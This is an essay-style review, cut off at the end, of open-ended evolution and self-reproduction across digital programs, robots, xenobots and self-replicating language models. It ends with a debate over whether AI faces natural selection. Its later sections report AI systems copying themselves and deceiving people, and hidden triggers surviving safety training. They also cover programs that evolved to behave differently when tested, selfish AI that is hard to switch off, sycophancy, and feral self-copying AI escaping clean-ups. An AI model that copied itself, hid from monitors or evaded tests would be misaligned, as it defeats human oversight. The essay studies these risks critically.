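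One older method, evolutionary activity statistics, gives each component of a system, such as a gene, a counter that rises while the component persists. New components that last much longer than expected by chance suggest that adaptation is still going on. But researchers have to choose the components in advance, and the counter doesn't reflect whether a component has acquired a new function. A later set of measures, called MODES, tracks several signs of open-endedness, though some of them are meaningful only in Avida.

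López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure, Ω, for systems that move between distinct states. Ω is zero if a system settles into a single repeating cycle or keeps producing new states without repeating any. It rises when the system visits several lasting cycles in turn. This separates structured change from noise, but it seems an odd fit for the history of life, in which extinct species don't return. López-Díaz and colleagues present Ω as a measure of only one aspect of open-endedness.

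Even simple measures of diversity can mislead. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) studied a grid in which every living cell has its own small neural network and can inherit a mutated copy of a neighbour's. One standard measure, which counts cells that differ from the median state, stayed close to its maximum even when a single species dominated the grid. Checking only three of the 40 weights that could mutate missed most of the genetic change. At a mutation rate of 2% per weight, copying alters at least one of the 40 weights 55% of the time, but at least one of those three only 6% of the time. Across the experiments, settings that increased the diversity of the cells' states tended to reduce their genetic diversity.

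### Why digital ecosystems stall

Cicala and colleagues think the size of their programs limited what they could do, because 32 bytes may not have room for both copying and a more complicated calculation. They haven't tested this with longer programs. In the 1990s, Ray tried a much bigger world by running Tierra across a network of computers. He began with a program that had two specialized cell types. The programs kept this division of labour, but no further types evolved, so the extra space wasn't enough to produce them.

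As López-Díaz and colleagues point out, the physics and chemistry of life have hardly changed in 4 billion years, and evolution shows no clear sign of running out of new forms. Unchanging rules alone therefore can't explain why digital ecosystems stop producing novelty. How much the rules allow organisms to build may matter more. An improved version of POET from 2020 provides some evidence. The original described its obstacle courses with a handful of numbers, and after a while it mostly stopped producing courses that were both new and solvable. The improved version drew the terrain with pattern-producing networks like those in HyperNEAT, and the number of new solved courses kept rising until the end of the run.

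López-Díaz and colleagues suggest that rules should also depend on the current state of the system. In their simulated networks of 100 switches, fixed rules gave an Ω of zero, and several kinds of changeable rules gave higher values. But the rule that worked best in sparsely connected uniform networks scored close to zero in more varied ones, so the results only weakly support state-dependence as a general condition.

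Cicala and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether having too few niches stops digital ecosystems from producing novelty. They compared 32 connected niches with 32 separate runs, each with its whole population working on a single task. Each run used as much computation as all the niches together and had 32 times as many programs working on its task as a single niche. None of the separate populations got beyond the 15 simplest tasks, while the connected niches did far better. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference, perhaps because a program whose answer is off by one isn't necessarily close to a correct program.

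Contact between niches had to be limited. With no contact, no niche solved anything harder than a first-order polynomial such as 2x + 1. Programs also did worse on the harder tasks when half of all pairings were with programs from anywhere in the population. When 5% were, solutions to easy tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones. When Cicala and colleagues set the tasks in order of difficulty, the programs did worse on quadratic and cubic polynomials than when they followed a route taken from the family tree of earlier runs. Niches helped, but people supplied all 32 of them. In nature, organisms create new niches for one another, as Tierra's hosts did for its parasites.

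**Units that can't combine.** Turney thinks open-ended evolution needs more than variation, heredity and selection. He adds fission, in which organisms split into parts, fusion, in which they join to form larger ones, and cooperation, which stops the parts from reproducing at the expense of the whole. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria that became part of another cell. He checked his conditions against seven major transitions in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language, and found that they could account for all 15. That makes the conditions plausible, but he asked only whether they make such transitions possible. He didn't run a simulation to test whether adding them prevents stagnation.

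Digital ecosystems may stop producing novelty because they have too little computation. The single-task populations show that more programs don't always help, but their failure is weak evidence about what would happen with vastly more computation. One run of Cicala and colleagues' soup uses at most about 10¹⁵ processor instructions, while the lowest estimate for repeating the evolution of animal brains is 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Nobody has run a digital ecosystem close to that scale.

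## How living, robotic and software lineages reproduce

People supplied the processor, memory and electricity for the programs in Tierra, Avida and the later soups. A bacterium, by contrast, builds its own copying machinery from chemicals in its surroundings, and a lineage of robots without human help would need to do something similar.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann tried to work out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods some lineages have become much more complicated. But at first sight a machine seems to need both a complete description of what it builds and the means to build it, so it should be more complicated than its product, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

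Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as rigid bars, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld or cut. It has four components:

- A, the constructor, reads a description and assembles whatever it describes from the loose parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- C, the controller, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
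- φ(A + B + C), the description, records how to build the other three. It is a chain of bars in which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

To reproduce, C switches on B, which makes extra copies of the description. C then switches on A, which follows one of the copies to build a new A, B and C, using up that copy. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it.

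Because B copies the description, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need another one inside it, and so on forever. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and also duplicate when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The machine can also have a component, D, that does some other job and plays no part in copying. The description then includes D's design. A random change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C will usually produce a sterile offspring. A change in the part that covers D produces an offspring that has a modified D but can still reproduce. It passes on the modification because B copies the changed description. If some versions of D help a machine find parts or avoid damage, selection can improve D over many generations. A change to D itself, with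 no change to the description, disappears with the machine, like the blacksmith's strong arms. Von Neumann suggested counting the ability to pass on changes as part of self-reproduction, which would exclude crystals even though they make more of themselves.

Von Neumann later moved the design from floating parts to a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and proved that such a machine could exist there. In *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Umberto Pesavento describes the first working version, which he completed with R. Nobili in 1994 after extending the grid's rules. The proof settles the puzzle about complexity, but von Neumann's first design left out energy and assumed that the parts were already made.

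### Closure

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) call this the problem of closure. A system has closure if it can make or obtain everything it needs to copy itself, including materials, energy and the information to control the work. They describe a 1980 study in which NASA asked whether a self-replicating factory on the Moon could make every kind of part it contains, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A factory with 1,000 bearings can't make enough of them if its bearing machine wears out after making 800. Adding a second bearing machine may not help, because the factory would then have to make that machine's parts too.

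Studies of manufacturing in space have concluded that factories there could make 90–96% of what they need. People would have to supply the rest. Engineers call these supplies "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans need but can't make. Microchips top most lists of such parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the equipment for making microchips weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains.

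Even a small gap in closure can limit how fast a lineage grows. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of a copy of itself by weight, and people ship in the other four tonnes. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and require 4,092 tonnes of shipped parts. If people send only four tonnes a year, the lineage gains one factory a year, however quickly the machines can work, so the people who supply those parts control its reproduction.

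Freitas and Merkle see no fundamental obstacle to full closure. They repeat the argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, can build more factories. This is good evidence about materials and energy, but people do a lot of the work in those factories, so it is weaker evidence about a lineage that has to operate without people.

Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, considers what a self-replicating machine could make from lunar materials. He regards the electric motor as the critical part and reports progress in 3D printing one. For memory he proposes magnetic cores, which computers used before memory chips. Choosing simpler technology is sensible, because a crude machine that can make all its parts would spread further than a sophisticated one that can't. However, 3D printing a motor is still far from 3D printing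 a complete printer.

Closure also depends on what the surroundings supply. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has the smallest genome of any organism that biologists can grow in culture, about 580,000 letters, or 145 kilobytes at two bits each. It can survive with such a small genome partly because it lives in people and takes many of the chemicals it needs from them ready-made.

### Evolving robot bodies

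Nobody is known to have built a robot that copies itself from raw materials, so researchers who evolve robots handle the reproduction themselves, usually in simulation. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. He encoded them indirectly, with instructions for repeating a part, so one mutation could change several legs at once. A typical run of 100 generations, with 300 creatures in each, took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

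Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack turned evolved designs into physical robots in 2000. Their robots consisted of bars, motors that changed the length of a bar, and a small neural network. Populations of 200 evolved in simulation for 300 to 600 generations, scored by distance travelled. A 3D printer then made the winners' bodies out of plastic, and people snapped in the motors. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, point out that both projects scored mainly how well a body performed a task. The scores therefore gave little information about whether a body could keep going on the energy available, as an animal must.

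In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida moved the evaluation out of simulation too. A robot arm glued plastic cubes, some with motors, into small robots, and a camera measured how far each one moved. Each experiment had ten generations of ten robots. Building and testing one robot took about ten minutes, so an experiment took about 17 hours. By the end, the fastest robots were about twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation. At ten minutes per candidate, the 30,000 places in Sims's run would have taken seven months. The robots also relied on the arm to build each generation, and the arm couldn't build another arm.

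Gradient descent now also competes with evolution as a way to design robots. In 2023, David Matthews and colleagues used it to design a walking robot's body in 26 seconds on an ordinary computer. They improved a single design over about ten attempts instead of evolving a population.

Robot bodies and controllers that work in simulation often do worse in the real world, a problem researchers call the reality gap. One of Lipson and Pollack's robots moved almost exactly as far as it had in simulation. Another covered 85 centimetres in simulation but only 23 in reality (adjusted for the physical robot's smaller size), because its limbs slipped.

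Selection tends to make this worse, because picking the highest of thousands of simulated scores favours candidates that do better in simulation than they would in reality. Xie and colleagues add that a mismatch can change what kind of solution evolves as well as how good it is. Engineers can reduce the gap by randomly varying friction, motor strength and sensor noise in simulation, so that a design has to work under many conditions. Adrian Thompson did something similar when he tested his circuits on several chips. This takes more evaluations, though, and doesn't help with anything the simulator leaves out.

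### Xenobots

Living cells can do part of the construction themselves. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard used an evolutionary algorithm to design tiny bodies from two kinds of simulated tissue, one passive and one that contracts. They then built some of the best designs by hand from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. These bodies, called xenobots, could crawl across a dish.

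A year later the same team reported that xenobots could replicate. These xenobots were balls of about 3,000 frog cells that swam by beating small hairs on their surface. When the team put a dozen of them in a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells, the xenobots pushed the cells into piles as they swam. Piles of at least about 50 cells could develop into new swimmers in about five days. The team called this "kinematic replication" because the parents made offspring by moving parts together rather than by growing and dividing.

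The offspring were smaller than their parents and made smaller piles of cells, so reproduction stopped after at most two rounds. An evolutionary algorithm then searched in simulation for a better shape and found one like Pac-Man, with a mouth that collects cells. When the team cut parents into this shape, reproduction lasted up to four rounds.

The offspring of these parents were balls again. Their cells contained frog DNA, but it did not encode the Pac-Man shape, so there was no description of the shape to copy into the next generation. People also had to supply fresh cells for every round. The xenobots therefore replicated without inheriting the trait that made them good at it, and that trait evolved only in the computer.

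### Copying a language model and evolving one

Software has the opposite problem, because an exact copy of a trained model inherits everything. Researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves in tests. Sipper, in *Self-Replication*, distinguishes replication from reproduction, which involves mutation or crossover and can therefore lead to evolution. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, applies much the same distinction to AI, arguing that a model that copies its own weights perfectly produces no variation and so can't evolve.

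Hintze therefore built small language models that make mistakes. The first follows von Neumann's plan closely. Its genome is a 1,791-character program, which the computer uses twice. Running the program creates a small neural network and trains it on the program's own text. The trained network then writes the program out again, one character at a time, and any errors are mutations.

Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of each 20, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and none of the others worked, because nearly any change breaks a program this short. When Hintze added unused text to the program, a mutation in that text did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

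To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze made one that copied badly and gave it settings that mutations could change in small steps. Each member of a population of 100 had the same amount of computation for training itself and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, two mutations raised the share of exact copies from 5.5% to 92%. An earlier experiment had selected for copying speed alone. A mutant that hardly trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places, but none of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

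In another experiment, each model's weights were its genome, and the model wrote a program that copied them with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The populations were meant to get better at a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, but they improved only from 50% to an average of 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve survived because two stray characters had disabled the instruction that made the mutations. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

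Hintze got a much better result by confining most of the mutations to the 64 characters that controlled play. That lineage played the game perfectly after 107 steps. The 64 characters have the same role as von Neumann's D, because they can change without affecting the copying. The lesson for designers of evolving machines is to protect the copying machinery and let the rest vary. Hintze's protection was imperfect, because mutations outside the 64 characters doubled the computation needed for each copy. Selection didn't remove these mutations because it was based only on the game score.

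These models had at most about a million parameters and knew almost nothing. Hintze also tried to make Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reproduce by teaching a new network from its own output. The child learned to copy the genome almost perfectly. Its training on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented processor and cost $100–200, but left it with only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. The smallest model in the study that could write a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as this parent. So at present, the models that can write the program for reproducing by teaching are too expensive to reproduce that way.

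Copying the weights takes far fewer resources, but the copy can't do anything until it runs. A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about seven minutes. While it runs, the copy needs a processor with enough memory and several hundred watts of electricity. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even the copying command belongs to the operating system, not the file. Hintze doesn't think this dependence disqualifies software from evolving, since viruses use a cell's machinery and people need amino acids that their bodies can't make. That seems right, but it matters a good deal whether someone can cut off the resources the software needs.

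### Three kinds of lineage compared

| | Living | Robotic | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying time | About 20 minutes for a fast bacterium, about 25 years for people | No complete copy yet; ten minutes to build and test a simple robot from ready-made cubes | Minutes for a 54-gigabyte file; two days for a poor copy of a small model by teaching |
| Fidelity | From one error in 1,000 letters (some RNA viruses) to about one in 100 million per generation (mammals) | Exact for the design, but bodies differ in their parts and assembly | Exact for a file; partial for teaching |
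| Inheritance of learning | Very little through DNA, some through teaching | The control program copies, but may need adjusting to each body | Complete if the weights are copied; about a third in Hintze's teaching experiment |
| Energy | Food or sunlight that the organism collects; about 100 watts for a resting person | Batteries or mains electricity | Several hundred watts for each high-end processor |
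| Dependence on human industry | None for wild species | Complete for motors and electronics, and usually for assembly | Complete for chips and power, though one computer can run many generations |

Xenobots don't fit any of the columns well. Their cells come from a living lineage, their shapes come from software, and they depend on a laboratory.

### Which lineages selection would favour

Without human industry, only living things can keep reproducing, because no robot or AI model can make all its own parts. Even if engineers built machines that could, microbes would probably still spread faster. Microbes that divide once a day could in principle double 365 times in a year, while a factory that takes a year to copy itself would double once.

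But copying speed mostly determines which lineage fills empty space. When a place is full, slower competitors can win by taking resources from faster ones, as trees do when they shade out weeds. Solar panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store around 1% of it, so a fully closed machine lineage might eventually displace plants despite copying itself slowly. It would have no living competitors on the Moon's surface, which has no air or liquid water. So the case for living things depends more on how difficult closure is than on any general superiority of biology.

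Software has the advantage where computers are plentiful and the work keeps changing. One model can learn something and pass it to a million copies, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning. But the copies need processors to run on. If each copy needs one processor and 10,000 suitable ones are available, a single model whose copies double every seven minutes fills them in about an hour and a half. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build and connect more chips.

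A lineage can thrive despite this kind of dependence. Wheat depends on farmers, and it covers more land than any other crop. Viruses depend entirely on cells and are extremely common. But people can stop buying chips or switch them off, whereas a cell can't decide to stop making the machinery that a virus uses. Fast copying and inherited learning therefore help a software lineage only while it has processors to run on, and which other traits selection favours depends on who controls those processors.

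Whether to evolve or engineer a system depends partly on how well anyone can predict what will work. If the goal is clear and the simulator is accurate, an engineer can design a robot in half a minute and has little reason to breed thousands. Evolution is more useful when conditions are unknown or keep changing and the population can survive many failures, as when bacteria are exposed to a new antibiotic. A fixed design that copies itself perfectly can't adapt to a change its designers didn't expect.

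Even so, selection can favour the perfect copier for a long time before such a change occurs. In the first of Hintze's lineages, about 14 of 20 offspring could reproduce. If a rival copied itself without errors, all 20 of its offspring could reproduce, and after ten generations it would have about 35 times as many descendants. An evolving lineage can make up for this only if it finds large improvements quickly. Hintze concludes that Darwinian evolution among language models may limit itself, because a model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

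That conclusion applies to random copying errors, but changes to a model could also be deliberate. Hintze suggests a lineage in which each model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and has not tested it. It would combine a computer's accurate copying with some of an organism's ability to adapt, and it would be hard to classify as either evolved or engineered. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest has argued that the two processes are already becoming difficult to separate in software. Nobody has shown that such a lineage could keep its skills over many generations, since further training can damage older skills, as it sometimes did in the experiments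 with evolution strategies.

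## Whether AI systems are already under natural selection

People copy the AI models they like, build new versions from them and stop using the rest, so a model can become common without copying itself. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this satisfies the conditions for natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicts that competition among companies and armies will favour selfish AI systems, even if nobody sets out to build them.

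### Selection by competition

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. To support the first claim, he goes through Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because developers build different models and users adapt them to different jobs. Some versions spread more than others because people buy, copy and imitate them more.

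Heredity is the least obvious condition, since models don't have offspring. Hendrycks replaces it with "retention", which requires only that each version resemble earlier ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits network designs, training data and methods. Web browsers evolved this way without reproducing. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology underlying Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival product.

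Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner and helps the killers' genes spread. A company is more likely to keep an AI system that is deeply embedded in its daily work, because that system is harder to switch off. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and may earn more. Hendrycks expects developers who build more restrained systems to lose out to those who don't.

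He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, was more capable but much harder to understand, and language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't planned. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that selfish behaviour is spreading. His definition of selfish behaviour is also very broad. He says that a system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, a description that would also fit the mechanical loom.

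In terms of the Price equation, the argument holds only if selfishness has a positive covariance with the number of copies. Suppose 20 of 100 AI assistants have a habit that makes them hard to replace. Each year, companies keep 90% of these and 70% of the others, and replace the rest with copies of the survivors. After ten years, about three quarters of the assistants have the habit. But if developers notice the habit and withdraw half of the assistants that have it each year, only 45% of them survive each year and their share falls to 0.3% after ten years, even though Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

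### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think these conditions are too easy to satisfy to support such a specific prediction. Their paper *The Selfish Machine?* uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. Wolves are close to the textbook case, while empires are marginal because they compete and grow but don't clearly reproduce.

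| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any earlier system, including a competitor's |
| Reproduction | Organisms reproduce themselves | People decide which systems to copy and develop |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

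Inheritance from competitors weakens selection between lineages. If every company adopts a good idea within months, no company's models gain a lasting advantage from it. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting, which leads them to compare AI with domesticated animals.

Biologists usually count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, so selection favoured obedience. Dogs underwent variation, heredity and selection, just as wolves did, but the result was nearly the opposite of selfishness. AI models are domesticated in the same sense. People control how new models are made, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving altered copies of itself.

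Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He shows that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, then predicts traits that selection tends to produce only when nobody is choosing which variants to keep. Their objection seems right, so being under selection doesn't imply that AI systems will become selfish. They could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

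Breeders also get traits they didn't ask for. Potato breeders, for example, have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Many AI systems are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. Hendrycks warned that human feedback could reward this. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* treats sycophancy as a sign of how strongly people select for helpful and obedient systems. Both can be right, because people do the selecting and select partly for what pleases them in the moment.

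Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer as it spread. But a plane crash is obvious to everyone, and the airline pays for it. Customers might not notice an AI system slowly becoming harder to replace, and strangers might bear the damage it did.

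### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss the comparison with domestication in their PNAS paper *Evolvable AI*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think the comparison is misleadingly comforting. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which didn't make the animals any better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and getting around a restriction is partly a cognitive problem.

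They also think a system could be dangerous long before it was as intelligent as a person. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. An AI system that copied itself efficiently might do harm simply by using resources people need.

Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control than they used to be. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that skill alone isn't enough to produce such a desire, but they are poor evidence about general-purpose agents, because they have no information about the people who run them and can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that chess programs lack "situational awareness", an understanding of what they are and how they affect the world, and expect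 developers to build systems that have it.

Control over reproduction is also less centralized for AI than in a single breeding programme. Anyone can download, copy or retrain an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. In passages that Boudry quotes, they add that a company may select its models for docility, while websites using them select for the ability to attract attention and criminals select for usefulness in attacks.

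Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed crops without any central plan, and dog owners took different breeds in different directions. He thinks that having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is a good reply to the idea that decentralized selection must be blind, but more breeders also means more chances for one to lose control. If each of 1,000 developers has an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing a system that copies itself, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so in a given year.

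### Deception and testing

Breeders can select against deception only if they can detect it. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems already deceive people and keep hidden triggers after safety training. Boudry thinks much of the apparent deception comes from models continuing a story, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which puts deception at a disadvantage. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

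Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs produced this kind of deception when some of them evolved to stop copying themselves only when his system tested them. The programs did not intend to deceive anybody, and Ofria controlled the test throughout. But they were reproducing by themselves, which language models in ordinary use don't do. The experiment supports Müller and colleagues on how badly a test can fail, and Boudry on the conditions that this kind of deception needs.

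Boudry also cites a claim that newer models do better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour fits what people want. This is encouraging, but the tests can't rule out behaviour that appears only outside them.

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues say that the evaluation of complex AI systems is inevitably "phenotypic". Testers judge a system by what it does, much as Johannsen's bean growers chose seeds by size, so they can miss rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses would miss it about 90% of the time, and a billion uses would produce about 10,000 disasters. This problem doesn't depend on evolution, but selection can make it worse by favouring systems that happen to fail only in cases nobody tests.

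### Imperfect containment and computer viruses

*Evolvable AI* also compares attempts to contain self-copying AI with antibiotics. Unless the treatment kills every bacterium, it favours the ones that resist it. Suppose that a million copies of a program are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the ones that hide. If the survivors multiply back to a million, with each kind keeping its share, about 0.5% now hide. After a second clean-up and recovery, 20% hide, and after a third, 93% do.

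This requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and multiply again between clean-ups. If every copy were identical, or if people had to make each one, a clean-up would only reduce the number of copies. So the antibiotic argument explains why escaped AI might be hard to get rid of, but not how likely it is to escape.

Boudry accepts this argument and even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will "go feral", by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects an arms race that neither side wins outright, as with computer viruses. Virus writers sometimes gain an advantage, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. A commenter on Boudry's blog calls viruses and worms (programs that spread through networks) a "natural experiment" in self-propagating software that has been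 running since the 1980s.

The experiment tested something much weaker than evolving AI. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because they copy themselves without mutation or recombination. Polymorphic viruses change their code with each copy, but usually only how it looks to antivirus software, and people write the new attacks. The record therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep up with programs that improve their own methods of attack.

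Boudry argues more generally that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that does so usually dies out too, and the same would apply to software that depends on people for chips and electricity, though it could still do enormous damage before that happened. Boudry acknowledges an exception, that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI that people use for defence.

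### The reply and the call for thresholds

Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They rely heavily on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. When the possible damage includes the collapse of society, they think policy should be based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

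They also say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, could help an AI system gain the ability to copy itself with variation. They cite the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves as evidence that this could happen soon. They had compared the danger to a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry had objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time. They agree about the virus, but say they meant that people knew how such diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

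The precautionary principle supports some of the proposals in *Evolvable AI* better than others, because the version the paper quotes calls for "cost-effective" measures. Stopping AI systems from copying themselves without supervision would have little effect on most users, and Boudry also thinks that such systems should probably be banned. However, the paper also asks for complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. If that covers every copy and every modified version, it would probably end open-weight models. Whether such control is cost-effective depends on how that loss compares with the reduction in risk.

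Rana and Singh think regulators first need a way to recognize evolvable AI. They would check each system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools, code or parameters persist and can be inherited.
- It has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or the ability to avoid detection.
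- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or a robot.

As an example of why this is becoming urgent, they cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. They want developers to record each system's ancestry and to release systems only if they meet certain conditions. For example, a system must not acquire cloud computers by itself, and developers must be able to revoke each variant.

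These checks are sensible, and regulators would learn much more from them than from a list of a model's abilities. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their conditions are mostly yes-or-no rules without numbers. They don't say how much inherited variation is too much, or how to combine the five properties into a decision.

### What counts as a major transition

*Evolvable AI* warns in its subtitle of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the idea of major transitions in the 1990s. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been only seven or eight in nearly 4 billion years.

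Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes two kinds of change that people call major transitions. The first changes how organisms store and pass on information, and arguably includes the origin of language. The second also produces a new kind of individual, as when genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe took in another and became the ancestor of complex cells, cells formed animals, and some insects formed colonies.

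For groups to become a new kind of individual, they must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as wholes, just as the members of any evolving population do. Honeybee colonies differ from one another, they produce new colonies, and a new colony resembles its parent because both come from the same line of queens. The parts usually lose much of their independence. Most workers in a bee colony have no offspring, and mitochondria can no longer live outside cells.

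How such a group starts is hard to explain, because selection can't improve the group's reproduction until the group reproduces. Rainey's answer is "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings at first make the group's reproduction possible. He describes a pond where single cells settle on separate reeds and grow into mats. When one mat collapses, a cell from another mat can colonize the empty reed and start a similar mat. The arrangement of the reeds therefore lets the mats reproduce and inherit traits in a loose sense.

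Rainey also reports a laboratory version with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues put mixtures of them into 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds the communities still contained both strains. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, green took over, because it grew faster. So selection on whole communities can overcome selection on the cells inside them, even when the communities depend on researchers to reproduce.

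### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey thinks society could provide a scaffold for people and AI. Suppose everyone had to carry an AI device, and each child's device received a copy of the parents' algorithms. Families would then pass down human genes and AI algorithms together. If people with some combinations of genes and algorithms had more children than others, selection would act on the pair. Over many generations, people and AI might come to depend on each other so much that the rule was no longer necessary.

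Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could lead to selection on humans and AI as a unit. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, an announcement from Rainey's own institute, calls the idea speculative. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which it might happen:

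- **Shared infrastructure.** AI systems persist and influence who has children, but they don't reproduce. Rainey puts current language models here, because retraining carries improvements forward without producing independent offspring.
- **Partnership.** AI lineages reproduce on their own and become dependent on people, and people on them, as with partners in a biological symbiosis.
- **Inheritance in families.** Parents pass AI systems to their children, as in the device example. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

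People might not be in charge of the result. When two microbes merged to form complex cells, the descendants of one built the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI.

His conditions are far from being met. Few parents give their children a distinctive AI system, and any inherited differences would have to last. If a developer updates its models four times a year, it will make about a hundred updates in a 25-year human generation. Unless the parents' version survives them all in some form, the child's AI will be more like everyone else's than like the parents'. Selection on human families would also take centuries to have much effect.

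Businesses might be a faster route. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines and knowledge in a portable AI system, copy the system to another place and recruit people around it. The new company would then resemble its parent, and markets would favour the kinds that produced the most offspring. This could take months instead of decades. But people would still decide whether to open each new company, so at first the process would be closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

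### Which conditions current systems meet

The conditions in this debate are replication, heritable variation, selection and independence from people. Today's AI systems meet different combinations of them.

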